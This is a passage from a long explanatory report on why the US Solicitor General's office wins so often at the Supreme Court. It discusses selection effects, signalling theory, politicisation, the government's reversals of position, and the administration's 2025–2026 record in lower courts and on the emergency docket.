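| Current SG lawyers and lawyers who never worked there | 20 points higher for current SG lawyers |
| Current SG lawyers and former ones | 14 points higher for current SG lawyers |
| Former SG lawyers and lawyers who never worked there | No significant difference |

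In the unmatched data, former SG lawyers seemed to have an edge of about 8 points over lawyers who had never worked in the office. That edge disappeared when Black and Owens compared former SG lawyers with similarly experienced lawyers in similar cases. They conclude that the advantage comes from the office, and that any standing its lawyers have with the Court seems to end when they leave.

This is good but not conclusive evidence against the better-lawyers explanation. The matched comparison included only 125 appearances by former SG lawyers and 729 by others. Black and Owens calculated that a sample of this size had an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage of 8.5 points, but they used a lenient 20% significance threshold. At the usual 5% threshold, the same kind of calculation gives a chance of only about 40%. The comparison could therefore have missed a modest personal advantage. There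 is some sign of one in the first two comparisons, where the office's lead was 6 points smaller over its own former lawyers than over other outsiders.

Lat's *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can't Win Them All* reports on research that found only a slight edge for star advocates overall. Lisa Blatt, a former lawyer in the Solicitor General's office, was an exception, with a win rate of 88.9%. Her record is weak evidence of what the office taught her, because among hundreds of lawyers a few will have outstanding records by luck or through their choice of cases.

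Black and Owens also think the comparison counts against selection because, they suggest, a lawyer who learned to recognise winning cases in the SG's office could use that knowledge in private practice. But private lawyers may have less freedom to act on it. The SG loses little by declining to appeal a weak case or to support a weak party, while a private lawyer usually argues whatever case a paying client has. Nelson and Epstein observe that ambitious lawyers compete even for cases they expect to lose, because any Supreme Court argument adds to their experience. Former SG lawyers could therefore be as good as ever at spotting winning cases and still lose their advantage because they can no longer turn down weak ones.

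Evidence from the states also suggests that the office matters. Some states have created their own solicitor general's offices. Using matching, Owens and Wohlfarth (2014) found in *State Solicitors General, Appellate Expertise, and State Success* that lawyers from those offices were significantly more likely to win in the Supreme Court than other lawyers representing states. A specialised office can therefore have an advantage without speaking for the federal government, although state offices may choose their cases too.

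Black and Owens found that the government wins more often when the Solicitor General (SG) argues the case than when a deputy does. Scherer thinks this fits poorly with their view that the justices trust the office for its professionalism, because most deputies are career lawyers and the SG is a political appointee. The difference may also come from case selection, since the SG decides which cases to argue personally.

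### Experience on the other side

The government succeeds as a party partly because the lawyers opposing the SG are often new to the Court. Nelson and Epstein studied 1,080 cases between the 1980 and 2017 Terms in which the SG's office represented a party. The government won 65% of the cases. In two-thirds of the cases, the opposing lawyer had never argued before the Court.

Nelson and Epstein matched experienced opponents with novices on whether they argued for the petitioner, their political side, whether they had clerked at the Court or worked for a Washington firm, their law school, and the era of the Court. An opponent with at least one earlier argument was nearly 14 percentage points more likely to win the case than a similar novice, and 11 points more likely to win an individual justice's vote.

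If every novice opposing the SG had been an experienced lawyer and had gained the full 14 points, the government's success rate would have fallen from 65% to roughly 56%. The SG was the petitioner in about half of these cases, so the base rates would predict a little over 50%. Opponents' inexperience could therefore account for more than half of the government's lead over the base rates when it is a party. McGuire was probably right that experience matters a great deal, even if it doesn't explain the whole lead.

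Experienced lawyers might also get better cases. Nelson and Epstein checked for this in 214 cases in which the government's opponent had asked the Court for review. If veterans took over promising cases once the Court agreed to hear them, the new lawyer would tend to be a veteran. In the 21% of cases that changed lawyers, veterans and novices took over about equally often, and the switch made no difference to who won. This suggests that veterans were not taking over the opponents' stronger cases, but it cannot show whether the SG chooses strong cases.

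### What matching cannot remove

Matching makes two groups alike only in the features that the researchers recorded. Nelson and Epstein write that even exact matching is "no silver bullet", because it still assumes that nothing else important differs between the groups. For the SG, the obvious possible difference is the strength of the case. The office learns about that from the agencies and the parties before it files, and no dataset includes what it learns.

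Black and Owens measured the strength of a case by whether there was a dissent in the lower court and whether lower courts disagreed. Both measures are crude, because two cases can each have a dissent in the lower court and still differ greatly in how well the facts or the statute support one side. Both also come from a database that records whether the Supreme Court's own opinion mentioned the dissent or the disagreement. Black and Owens see this as useful because it points to the better cases. But the justices write the opinion after they have decided, and may be more likely to mention a dissent that supports their result.

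Nelson and Epstein looked for a better measure but found none. The length of an opinion and the number of later citations to it reflect its author's work as well as the case. Amicus briefs are a poor measure because experienced lawyers are better at recruiting allies to file them.

An invented example shows how much hidden strength would be needed to produce Black and Owens's result. Suppose that a set of matched cases looks uniform to the researcher but contains strong cases, which win 80% of the time, and weak ones, which win 40% of the time. The SG has no influence at all. If three-quarters of the SG's cases are strong and only a quarter of the others are, then:

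SG's side: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

Other lawyers' side: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%

This reproduces the 20-point advantage exactly, but it requires a very large hidden difference, with strong cases three times as common on the SG's side as on the other. If 60% of the SG's cases and 40% of the others were strong, the advantage would be only 8 points, less than half of the estimate. A hidden difference of this smaller size seems quite likely, because the SG's office can refuse cases.

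Selection probably doesn't explain all of the government's advantage. To account for the full 20 points, the SG would have to be extremely good at spotting strengths in a case that the matching misses. Selection alone also doesn't easily explain why some justices vote against their predicted views, or why the Court uses the SG's wording in cases the SG loses. But the 20-point figure probably overstates the government's influence, and no study shows by how much.

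### An experiment that would settle it

Random assignment would separate the effect of the Solicitor General's (SG's) brief from the strength of the case. The SG would write a brief in every case the office wanted to enter, and a coin toss would decide whether the justices saw it. Strong and weak cases would then be spread evenly across both groups, even where researchers couldn't measure their strength. Because the SG would have picked a side in every case, researchers could compare how often that side won in each group, and any difference beyond chance would come from the brief.

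Such an experiment would need about 180 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between win rates of 50% and 70%. The SG backed a side as amicus in 25 decided cases in the 2021 Term, so at that rate the experiment would take about seven Terms. But the government would have to stay silent in half the cases it cared about, and the justices would have to give up advice they value. Black and Owens describe a similar experiment to measure the effect of former SG lawyers, which would randomly assign lawyers to cases, and call it impossible.

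Some lower courts randomly assign cases to public defenders, which let the economist David Abrams and the law professor Albert Yoon measure the effect of experience. According to Nelson and Epstein, Abrams and Yoon found that veteran defenders reduced their clients' average sentence by almost 20% compared with novices. This is strong evidence that a lawyer's experience affects results, but it does not show whether the government's standing with judges does.

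Nobody has run such a test on the SG, and the Court's practices create few natural experiments. Covert and Wang found that between the 2010 and 2019 Terms, the justices granted 306 of the SG's 307 requests to argue as an amicus, against 15 of 43 from everyone else. Researchers therefore have almost no refused SG requests to compare with the granted ones. The invited brief at the cert stage comes closest to an experiment because the Court chooses the case, but the SG still chooses what to recommend.

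## Why do justices side with the Solicitor General, and is their independence at risk?

If some justices vote differently because the Solicitor General (SG) has taken a side, their reasons determine how worrying that is. They may trust the SG's lawyers, who have been reliable in hundreds of earlier cases, or learn something from the SG's brief that the parties left out. They may share the President's politics. They may also want to avoid a quarrel with the executive branch, which carries out the Court's rulings. Only this last reason involves pressure.

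### A reputation to protect

The Solicitor General's lawyers return to the same nine justices within weeks, so a misleading brief could hurt their chances in future cases. A private lawyer who may never argue before the Court again has less reason to worry about this.

*The SG's Indefensible Advantage* (Caplan, 2021) describes how the office of the Solicitor General (SG) traditionally earned the justices' trust. The SG sometimes "confesses error" by asking a court to overturn a judgment that the government won but the SG considers unjust. The SG may also sign a brief but add a note that it gives the view of part of the government, not the SG's own, which lawyers in the office call "tying a tin can" to the brief. Both practices can make the government lose a case, so they make the office's other statements easier to believe.

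The same reputation helped the SG resist political superiors, because the office could tell them that the Court would punish a weak, politically motivated argument. In 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy wanted to urge the Court to require state voting districts of equal population. The SG, Archibald Cox, thought that rule too simple. Kennedy lobbied him quietly but did not order him to support it, and Cox filed a brief proposing a similar rule. The Court adopted the equal-population rule itself in 1964.

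A 1977 Justice Department memorandum, the only official statement on the Solicitor General's role, put the custom of the office's independence in writing. The Attorney General has the legal power to overrule the Solicitor General but, according to the memorandum, should rarely use it, because the Attorney General's political duties might "cloud a clear vision of what the law requires".

This history explains why a justice might reasonably trust the SG, but it does not show that trust changes votes. If trust does change votes, the SG should win less often after damaging it, such as by pushing the President's agenda too hard or reversing a position after an election. Researchers have studied both behaviors.

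### What a justice can learn from the SG's choice of side

Bailey, Kamoie and Maltzman (2005), in *Signals from the Tenth Justice*, offer an explanation that combines information with politics. They use signalling theory, which studies how people should interpret advice from someone who knows more than they do but may want something different. Applied to the SG, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The SG knows more than a justice does about how strong each side's case is, partly from consulting the federal agencies.
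2. The justice cannot see all of that information, but does see which side the SG backs and knows roughly where the SG stands politically.
3. The justice asks how strong a case must be for someone with those politics to back that side.
4. If the two have similar politics, the justice can take the SG's choice at face value, because it is probably the one the justice would have made with the same information.
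5. If their politics differ, support for the SG's usual side means little, since the SG might back that side even with a weak case. Support for the other side means a lot.

Suppose, for illustration, that the strength of the liberal side's legal case is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A moderate justice would vote for the liberal side if the case's strength were above 50, but cannot measure it exactly. A conservative SG can measure it exactly, and backs the liberal side only if it is above 80.

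Before reading the SG's brief, the justice thinks there is a 50% chance that the liberal side deserves to win. If the conservative SG backs the liberal side, that side's strength must be above 80, so the justice can be certain it deserves to win. If the SG backs the conservative side, the liberal side's strength could be anything up to 80. The chance that it is below 50, meaning the conservative side deserves to win, is 50/80, or 62.5%, so the justice learns much less.

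The table adds a moderate SG, who backs the liberal side above 55, and a liberal SG, who backs it above 20.

| Solicitor General | If the SG backs the liberal side, chance that this justice would agree | If the SG backs the conservative side, chance that this justice would agree |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 100% | 62.5% |
| Moderate | 100% | 91% |
| Liberal | 62.5% | 100% |

The moderate SG's advice is useful in either direction, while the other two are most persuasive when they argue against their usual leaning.

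That leaning is relative to the justice. For a very conservative justice, who would vote for the liberal side only above 90, a conservative SG's support for that side raises the chance that the side deserves to win from 10% to 50%, which may still not be enough to win the vote. Something similar may have happened in *District of Columbia v. Heller*, when a Republican President's SG urged a lenient test for gun laws and the five conservative justices in the majority did not adopt it.

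Bailey and colleagues tested their theory on data from 1953 to 2002. They placed Presidents on the same left–right scale as the justices and used the President's position as the SG's. Justices were more receptive to SGs who were close to them politically. They were also likely to vote with an SG who took a conservative position despite being more liberal than they were, or a liberal position despite being more conservative.

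The President's politics are an imperfect guide to the SG's. *Locating U.S. Solicitors General in the Supreme Court's Policy Space* estimates each SG's position from the sides taken in amicus briefs. It places Robert Bork, a Republican appointee with a reputation as a strong conservative, only slightly to the right of Elena Kagan, a Democratic appointee. President Reagan's first two SGs, Rex Lee and Charles Fried, also differed considerably. Using the President's position as a proxy treats Lee and Fried as identical, and could misjudge when an SG is arguing against their own ideology.

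The voting pattern has another possible explanation: the justices in the example may be able to judge the strength of the case from the parties' briefs alone. The conservative SG would still back the liberal side only when its case was very strong, and the moderate justice would still vote for that side whenever the SG backed it, without having learned anything from the SG. To show that the SG's signal itself matters, a researcher would need to find a stronger pattern in technical cases, where justices are less able to judge for themselves.

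The SG's information is not always as good as the theory assumes. Covert and Wang found that the office's amicus briefs and arguments do not often contain facts about federal agencies that the Court could not get elsewhere, and that such facts have sometimes been unreliable. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), for example, the office assured the Court that the government helped deported people return if they later won their cases. In 2012 it wrote to the Court that this process might not have worked as consistently as its brief had implied.

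### When the office becomes more political

SGs now volunteer their views far more often than they used to. Caplan, using data from the political scientist Patrick Wohlfarth, gives the share of decided cases in which each SG filed an amicus brief without being asked:

| Solicitor General | President | Share of cases with a voluntary brief |
|---|---|---|
| Archibald Cox | Kennedy, Johnson | 7% |
| Robert Bork | Nixon, Ford | 10% |
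| Rex Lee | Reagan | 16% |
| Charles Fried | Reagan | 18% |
| Seth Waxman | Clinton | 28% |
| Theodore Olson | George W. Bush | 33% |
| Donald Verrilli | Obama | 32% |
| Noel Francisco | Trump | 25% |

Part of the increase in share comes from the Court deciding fewer cases, about 74 a Term in the 2010s compared with 150 in the 1960s. Cox's 7% was about ten briefs a Term and Verrilli's 32% about twenty-four, so the number of briefs more than doubled while the share more than quadrupled.

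Caplan sees the Reagan administration as the turning point in how political the briefs became. The administration pushed Lee out in 1985 because he had not argued for its social policies aggressively enough. "I'm the Solicitor General, not the Pamphleteer General," Lee told Caplan. Lee's successor, Fried, told the Senate that he should accept it cheerfully if the Attorney General overruled him.

*The Tenth Justice?* (Wohlfarth, 2009) found that the more politicised the Solicitor General's office was, the less likely the justices were to side with it as an amicus. Wohlfarth collected every amicus brief the office filed voluntarily from the 1961 through 2003 Terms. He excluded briefs the Court had requested because a Solicitor General who chooses to file is more likely to be pursuing the administration's goals. To measure politicisation, he classified the office's positions as liberal or conservative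 and added them up, counting a more one-sided record as more political.

We would expect this if the justices value the SG's credibility and notice when an SG uses it up. It also fits the signalling theory, because a justice learns little from an SG who backs the conservative side whatever the facts. But an SG with a strong agenda may also enter weaker cases to advance that agenda, and would then lose more often even if the justices trusted the office as much as before. Filing more briefs also doesn't necessarily make SGs more one-sided. *Locating U.S. Solicitors General* shows SGs becoming much quicker to file since the 1950s, but no clear movement towards the political extremes.

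### Allies, opponents and the need for cooperation

Politics also affects how individual justices treat the SG when the government is a party. *Signals from a Politicized Bar* (Boddery, 2019) examined every case between 1961 and 2007 in which the SG's office represented the United States. It found that the office had an advantage only with justices whose politics were compatible with the President's, while justices on the opposite side treated it like any other litigant.

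The political split was sharpest when the government was the petitioner and disappeared when it was the respondent. This is probably because the SG chooses which losses to appeal, so those cases look more like the administration's agenda. As a respondent, the office is defending a ruling that someone else has challenged.

Boddery studied votes on the outcome of a case, while Black and Owens studied votes on whether to hear one. This difference may explain why Boddery's result seems to conflict with Black and Owens's finding that even fully opposed justices followed the SG's advice 35% of the time. A justice can follow advice on whether to hear a case without committing to who should win.

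Boddery found that justices opposed to the President do not defer to the SG. The "strategic" school of political science would explain the SG's success by the Court's need for the executive to enforce its rulings. Boddery's finding suggests that this is not the main reason, because the justices opposed to the President need the executive's help just as much as the others.

The government should also do best when it is a party, because the Court then has to order the executive itself to do something. But in SCOTUSblog's figures for 2005 to 2009, the government did better as an amicus in every Term. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the SG has more freedom to choose amicus cases.

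### The "Tenth Justice" and oral argument

Defenders of the SG's special standing say it comes with special duties. Justice Lewis Powell wrote of a "dual responsibility" to the President and to the Court. Seth Waxman, while SG in 1998, said the relationship was one of duty, not privilege, and that the SG must respect precedent, bring the Court only cases that deserve its time, and be scrupulously accurate. On this view, justices listen to the SG because the SG gives up some of a normal lawyer's freedom to make any argument that might win.

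Covert and Wang tested this defence against the Court's record on oral argument. They recorded every amicus request to argue from the 1889 through 2019 Terms, using 131 annual volumes of the Court's official journal. They also read justices' private papers and interviewed lawyers who often appear before the Court. Oral argument suits this test because time is scarce and the Court normally does not explain whom it chooses to hear.

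In the early 1900s, the SG asked to argue as an amicus almost always to defend federal statutes and the actions of federal agencies, and the Court always agreed. Over time, SGs began asking to argue in political disputes with little connection to the federal government. In the late 1980s the Court refused 17% of the SG's requests, peaking at 28% in the 1987 Term, when Fried was SG, and justices criticised the office in internal memos. By the 2010s the Court was again granting almost every request, even though the SG was entering even more political cases.

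Covert and Wang conclude that the usual defences no longer justify the Court's treatment of the Solicitor General (SG). The SG's lawyers are very good, but private firms now have Supreme Court specialists too. They also argue that the SG's independence does not work as defenders describe. Every other lawyer has to serve a client, and in their view the SG can seem independent only because it is unclear who the SG's client is. They propose that the Court hear any amicus, including the SG, only on two conditions: a concrete interest in the case together with new legal reasoning, and an entirely new legal issue that the Court must address.

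Chief Justice John Roberts, a former deputy in the SG's office, expressed a similar worry while he was an appeals court judge. He said he would find it "very troubling" if the executive branch filed its views in every Supreme Court case, and added that its rate of about 80% was close to that.

Caplan agrees with Covert and Wang in a published reply and goes further. In his view, the 1977 memorandum was based on the assumption that law and politics can usually be separated, and few people who study the Court still believe this.

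The strongest defence he discusses comes from David Strauss, a law professor who worked for Lee. Strauss accepted in 1998 that the SG is a lawyer with a client and may properly advance the President's policies. But he argued that the SG should normally represent the government's long-term interests, because a political brief does not give the Court the help it most needs. Dreeben, who spent more than thirty years in the office, takes a similar view in *Stare Decisis in the Office of the Solicitor General* (2021). He thinks the SG should argue what the SG believes the law to be, even if an earlier SG disagreed, but only after a rigorous review that considers the office's credibility.

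The record of granted requests for argument time shows that the justices want to hear from the SG, but not that the extra minutes change any votes. The party the SG supports usually gives up the time willingly. The opponent has the most reason to complain, since it faces two skilled lawyers instead of one.

Some justices may also side with the Solicitor General (SG) for political reasons. Covert and Wang, quoted in Courthouse News, suggest that these justices benefit from a political actor who makes sophisticated arguments for their side and still has a reputation for neutrality. The Court's treatment of two SGs supports this. Fried and Francisco both took bold positions for conservative administrations, but the Court rebuked Fried and, by Covert and Wang's account, generally embraced Francisco. The Court had become more conservative by Francisco's time.

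### Persuasion or lost independence?

If the SG succeeds by persuading, that success should depend on the quality of the argument, and to some extent it does. Black and Owens found that even justices politically allied with the SG were less likely to follow advice that went against the weight of the law. Skill also helps states, which have no power over the Court. Owens and Wohlfarth found that states win more often when a lawyer from their own solicitor general's office argues the case.

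Lawyers who leave the Solicitor General's office seem to lose their advantage, though they are presumably just as skilled as before. The justices therefore seem to give some weight to who is making an argument, as well as to its quality. Justices who defer in this way to an adviser with a good record can still be independent.

#### Changes of position

A change of President offers a second test when the government reverses its earlier position. The reversal should make the justices harder to convince if they are weighing the government's reasons, but it should make no difference if they simply side with whoever is in power.

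Lemos and Widiss (2025), in *The Solicitor General, Consistency, and Credibility*, made the first comprehensive study of cases in which the Solicitor General (SG) reversed the government's legal position. They searched briefs, transcripts and opinions for phrases such as "upon further reflection" and "switched sides", then read 175 possible cases closely. They kept the 131 in which the SG's reading of the law differed from one that any government lawyer had given a court earlier. The government's side won 59% of these cases, which date from 1892 to the 2022 Term.

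| Where the government had argued the opposite | Cases | Government's side won |
|---|---|---|
| In the Supreme Court, in the same case | 13 | 31% |
| In the Supreme Court, in another case | 26 | 58% |
| In a lower court, in the same case | 49 | 65% |
| In a lower court, in another case | 43 | 63% |

The government won less often than the SG normally does as a petitioner and as an amicus, but not as a respondent. As a petitioner, it won 54% of its reversal cases, compared with the 70% to 80% that earlier studies report for petitioner cases generally. As an amicus, it was on the winning side 63% of the time, against the same normal range of 70% to 80%. As a respondent, it won 58%, which is normal.

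Reversing position seems to hurt the SG's chances, especially in the middle of a case, but Lemos and Widiss warn against reading much into these figures. The 31% rate is four wins in thirteen cases, and two more wins would have made it 46%. Five of those reversals came when the Biden administration replaced Trump's, and the Biden SG faced a Court with a conservative majority. Across all thirteen reversal cases they attribute to the Biden SG, the government won only 23%. Excluding those cases raises the overall win rate from 59% to 63%.

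Individual cases point in both directions. In September 2016, the Obama administration asked the Court to hear *NLRB v. Murphy Oil*, about whether employers can use arbitration agreements to stop workers from bringing claims as a group. The Court agreed in January 2017. *Presidential Reversal* (Blackman, 2017) recounts that the Trump administration's SG switched sides in June, before the case was argued. The employers, whom the SG now supported, won 5–4. In *Terry v. United States*, about shorter sentences for crack cocaine offences, the Biden SG dropped a position that the office had taken four months before. All nine justices, including the three liberals, rejected the new position.

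*Young v. United Parcel Service* (2015) shows how the win rate alone can overstate the justices' deference to the SG. The SG supported a pregnant worker whose employer had refused to excuse her from heavy lifting, although government lawyers had earlier defended a similar policy at the Postal Service. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who was sympathetic to such claims, opened the questioning by asking about the change. The worker won, so the case counts as a success for the SG, but the Court refused to rely on the new federal guidance the SG had cited, partly because it contradicted the government's earlier position.

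Justices' complaints about the government's reversals are not always sincere. Lemos and Widiss call some of them "more performative than real". In *Bates v. Dow AgroSciences* (2005), Justice Antonin Scalia asked the government's lawyer how its reading of a pesticide law could be clear when it had once argued the opposite. He then joined an opinion that partly agreed with the new reading. Dreeben noticed that justices commented much less on the Trump administration's reversals than on the Obama administration's, which looks like political agreement.

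Most reversals are not political. In 92 of the 131 cases, the SG departed from what government lawyers had said in a lower court. Reasons for reversals include new statutes, changed circumstances, disagreements between agencies and new Presidents. A justice who trusts the SG less after every reversal would penalise the office for correcting other lawyers' mistakes. Lemos and Widiss warn that this could discourage the government from reconsidering bad legal positions.

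#### Fear of reprisal

Fear of reprisal would be the clearest sign of lost independence, and the studies provide little evidence of it. Boddery finds that the President's opponents on the Court treat the SG as an ordinary litigant. That is hard to explain if justices are afraid, since a hostile President would have most reason to target those opponents. Justices were also willing to turn the SG down repeatedly in the late 1980s and to criticise the office among themselves. They have life tenure, so they have less to lose than many other officials.

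But these studies cannot rule out fear in particular cases. Boddery's data end in 2007, and Covert and Wang's in the 2019 Term. Neither study compares votes before and after a President threatened the Court, which would be the most direct test. Justices who voted out of fear would be unlikely to say so in their papers, and one such vote could decide a 5–4 case while barely changing an average. Lower-court judges may differ, because they face the government more often and some have become less willing since 2025 to presume that its officials act properly.

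## Has the government's advantage in court grown or shrunk?

The government's advantage has shrunk in the cases that the Supreme Court hears in full. It now wins about half of those in which it is a party, down from about two-thirds for much of the twentieth century. But since January 2025 it has won roughly 80% of its emergency requests to the Court, while losing about three-quarters of district court rulings.

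### The long decline in argued cases

Epstein and Posner (2020), in *Trump has the worst record at the Supreme Court*, calculated that President Trump had won 47% of the time, the lowest rate of any President back to at least Franklin D. Roosevelt. In a 2018 law review article, they had found that Presidents' success peaked under Ronald Reagan and then fell, to a little over half under Barack Obama. They considered whether the justices had become more confident about overruling the executive, and whether private firms' Supreme Court specialists had eroded the Solicitor General's (SG's) advantage in experience. Nelson and Epstein's later finding that experienced opponents do much better against the SG's office fits the second explanation.

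Brown and Epstein (2023), in *Is the U.S. Supreme Court a Reliable Backstop*, studied the 1937 to 2021 Terms. They counted argued cases that involved presidential power, including those in which the United States, a department or its head, an independent agency or the President was a party. ABA Journal's *Trump administration had worst Supreme Court record since at least FDR years* gives these win rates:

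| President | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average for the whole period | 65.2% |
| Obama | 52.4% |
| Trump, first term | 43.5% |
| Biden, through the 2021 Term | 56.5% |

Brown and Epstein tested three explanations for the low recent rates, including that the Court under Chief Justice John Roberts distrusts federal agencies in general and that it rules against Presidents when the stakes are high. To test the high-stakes explanation, they looked at disputes over presidential overreach that appear in constitutional law textbooks and cases that made the front page of the New York Times the day after the decision. Presidents won only 35% of these cases under Roberts, the lowest rate since 1937. A President's defeat may be more likely to make the front page than a victory, which would lower the figure. But that bias would also affect the figures for earlier Courts, so it does not easily explain the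 decline.

The third explanation is partisanship. In the high-stakes cases, Presidents won 58% of the time before justices they had appointed and 36% before other justices. Brown and Epstein call this a loyalty bias, but Presidents choose justices who already agree with them, so shared politics could also explain the gap.

Feldman's *How deferential is the Roberts court to presidential power?* extends the series through the 2024 Term using a different measure, the share of justices' votes cast for the United States when it was a party. That share was 64% under Chief Justice Warren Burger (1969–1986), 63% under William Rehnquist (1986–2005) and 49% under Roberts. Every current justice who has served under presidents of both parties, including the Democratic appointees, votes for the government more often when a Republican is President. Feldman leaves out emergency rulings and cases that name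 the President or a cabinet member instead of the United States, so many of the biggest recent disputes are missing.

Many of those disputes reached the Court in its 2025 Term, when it issued opinions in 58 argued cases, according to KION, a California television station. Wake Up To Politics' *Trump's Three Biggest Miscalculations* lists 44 actions the Court took in Trump-related cases between his re-election and 1 July 2026. Trump won 25, lost 11 and had mixed results in eight. Seven of the wins concerned his power to fire officials. Counting those seven as one win gives him 19 wins and 11 losses, a 63% win rate excluding the mixed results.

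That list mixes emergency orders with final decisions, so it does not extend Brown and Epstein's series, but it shows which cases the government lost. The Court rejected Trump's sweeping tariffs, his order ending birthright citizenship for some children, and his attempt to fire a governor of the Federal Reserve. It let him fire the heads of other independent agencies, which conservative lawyers had wanted for decades. The newsletter concludes that Trump wins when his policy matches the conservative legal movement's aims and loses when it goes further.

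### The record since January 2025

Challengers had filed 1,000 cases against the second Trump administration's policies by 19 November 2026, according to *Milestone Crossed* (Goodman, 2026). The New York Times tallied rulings on Trump's agenda from 20 January to 31 December 2025, covering 900 cases according to Raw Story. *Trump's appeal court judges have backed him 92% of time* (2026), a summary of the tally, reports government success rates of 25% in district courts, 51% in appeals courts and 88% in the Supreme Court. Based on the same figures, The Contrarian's *Donald Trump Is Losing in Court* reports that judges ruled against the government about two-thirds of the time overall.

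Adam Bonica, a political scientist at Stanford, separately counted district court rulings. Democracy Docket's *Trump’s Stunning Streak of Losses in Lower Courts* reports that in his count, the government lost 72% of rulings by Republican appointees and 80% of those by Democratic appointees. It lost 96% of all rulings in one month, but a single month is a poor guide to the usual rate.

The Supreme Court's emergency docket, which critics call the shadow docket, lets a party ask the Court to step in before a case goes through ordinary appeals. The government usually asks the justices to suspend a lower court's order so that a blocked policy can take effect while the lawsuit continues. According to Walker (2026), in *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush*, the second Trump administration filed its 41st application on 28 September 2026. That equals the total for Trump's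 entire first term. The Biden administration filed 19 in four years, and the George W. Bush and Obama administrations filed a combined eight in sixteen years.

Eskridge (2025) gives the results for Trump's first term. For the second, Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court has granted 83% of the Trump administration’s requests* (2025), Bannon (2026), in *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump*, and ABA Journal give running totals at three dates:

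| Source | Period | Government's record |
|---|---|---|
| Eskridge | First Trump term | 28 of 41 requests granted (68%) |
| Ballotpedia | January 2025 to 1 October 2025 | 19 of 23 decided requests granted in full (83%) |
| Bannon | January 2025 to March 2026 | 80% |
| ABA Journal | January 2025 to summer 2026 | 21 wins and 6 losses (78%) |

The last three rows are cumulative, so a slow fall in the total means that the newer results were noticeably worse than the early ones. If Ballotpedia and ABA Journal counted the same way, the government won only two more cases and lost two to five between October 2025 and the following summer. They may have counted differently, especially when the Court granted only part of a request.

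Supreme Court Report's *Emergency Applications*, which uses software to read the Court's dockets, also suggests a weaker recent record, with the government winning 6 of its last 12 requests. But the software seems to miss some grants, since it finds only 10 for the 2024 Term and Ballotpedia lists 19.

The government had mixed results at the Supreme Court in autumn 2026. In late September the Court let it resume deporting people to countries other than their own, and agreed to hear that case in full. On 2 November the Court refused the government an injunction against California, according to its *Order List* (2026). Later that month it allowed work to restart on a border wall through Big Bend National Park in Texas, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Lets DHS Resume Big Bend Wall Project*.

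Even a 50% success rate would be far above that of other applicants. Supreme Court Report counts 292 rulings on requests for temporary relief from all applicants over twelve months, and 20 grants (7%).

### Why the government loses below and wins above

The largest difference is probably who chooses the cases. In the district courts, challengers can pick the government's weakest policies and sue where judges are most likely to agree with them. In the Supreme Court, the Solicitor General decides which of its defeats the government takes there. Richard Re, a Harvard law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions*, warns that this can give an "exaggerated impression" of how much the justices agree with the administration.

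A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the government loses 750 of 1,000 cases in the district courts, and the justices would side with it in only 75 of those 750. A Solicitor General who could recognise most of those 75 might file 41 applications and win 33. The government's success rate would be 80%, although the justices would agree with the district judges in 90% of the cases the government lost.

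The government considers its priorities as well as its chance of winning when it decides which losses to appeal. An official quoted by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a liberal legal group, said that most of what the administration appeals is a priority for it. Some of the losses it doesn't appeal may therefore be low priorities rather than cases it expected to lose again.

Appeals court judges' votes also differ by the president who appointed them. In the New York Times tally, Trump's appointees voted for the government 133 of 145 times (92%). Other Republican appointees sided with it 68% of the time and Democratic appointees 27%. If judges voted independently at these rates, the government would win about 89% of the time before a panel of two Trump appointees and one Democratic appointee, and about 44% before a panel of one Trump appointee and two Democratic appointees. Judges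 on a panel hear the same arguments, so their votes are not independent, and the real gap between such panels could be wider.

District judges split much less by party in Bonica's figures, so it is hard to blame the government's losses in district court mainly on Democratic appointees. Republican appointees hold six of the nine Supreme Court seats, and the political scientist Farrier finds that the Court's emergency decisions so far fit the recent polarisation in presidential-power cases.

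The standard for temporary orders also matters. To get a preliminary injunction, a challenger must normally show that it is likely to win, that waiting would cause harm a later judgment could not repair, that this harm outweighs the harm the injunction would cause the other side, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. When the government asks the Supreme Court to suspend an injunction, the justices traditionally weigh similar factors.

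Vladeck, a law professor, thinks the most important reason for the government's success is that the justices have moved away from balancing the harms to the two sides. A district judge may block a policy because dismissed workers or deported migrants would suffer lasting harm. If the justices give that harm little weight, they can lift the judge's order even when the legal question is close.

The White House told Walker that the Supreme Court has consistently upheld its policies as lawful. The government's emergency wins are weaker support for that claim than they seem. Vladeck notes that the Court left some of them unexplained and decided most of the others on procedural grounds. In the Big Bend case, for example, the Court found that the judge who stopped the work probably lacked the authority to do so. Such a ruling does not settle whether the policy is legal.

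Emergency orders can still have lasting effects, because a dismissed workforce is hard to rebuild. They also sometimes predict the final decision. The Court temporarily let Trump fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission and later upheld the firing, and it protected the Federal Reserve governor at both stages.

In the 2025 Term, the full Supreme Court ruled on 133 emergency applications from all parties and granted 21, according to Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*. About five years earlier, it was ruling on around 70 a Term and granting eight to ten. Morales (2026), in *A Troubling Milestone*, attributes the growth in emergency rulings partly to the administration's defeats in lower courts and suggests that the justices have also become more willing to intervene.

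### The presumption of regularity

Under the presumption of regularity, courts normally assume that officials have done their duty properly and told the truth unless a challenger produces clear evidence otherwise. A judge who applies the presumption accepts an agency's stated reason for a decision without looking for a hidden one, and relies on an official's sworn statement without calling the official to testify. If the judge stops applying it, they may order the government to hand over documents, question officials under oath, or reject the stated reason as a pretext.

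Since January 2025, some judges have stopped applying the presumption of regularity, the assumption that government officials have carried out their duties properly. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) collects cases in which the administration gave courts grounds to drop the presumption, mainly by failing to comply with court orders and giving judges information they found untrustworthy. The collection establishes that some judges have lost trust in the government, but it does not show how often judges still apply the presumption as usual.

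A White House spokeswoman told Walker that Trump had faced an unprecedented number of injunctions from "activist lower court judges", and the Justice Department said its record on emergency applications shows how often lower courts block lawful policies without justification. This is a fair reply to some of the rulings, since the Supreme Court did suspend them. But it is weaker against a judge who caught an official making a false statement, because the justices can lift an order on procedural grounds without deciding whether the official was truthful.

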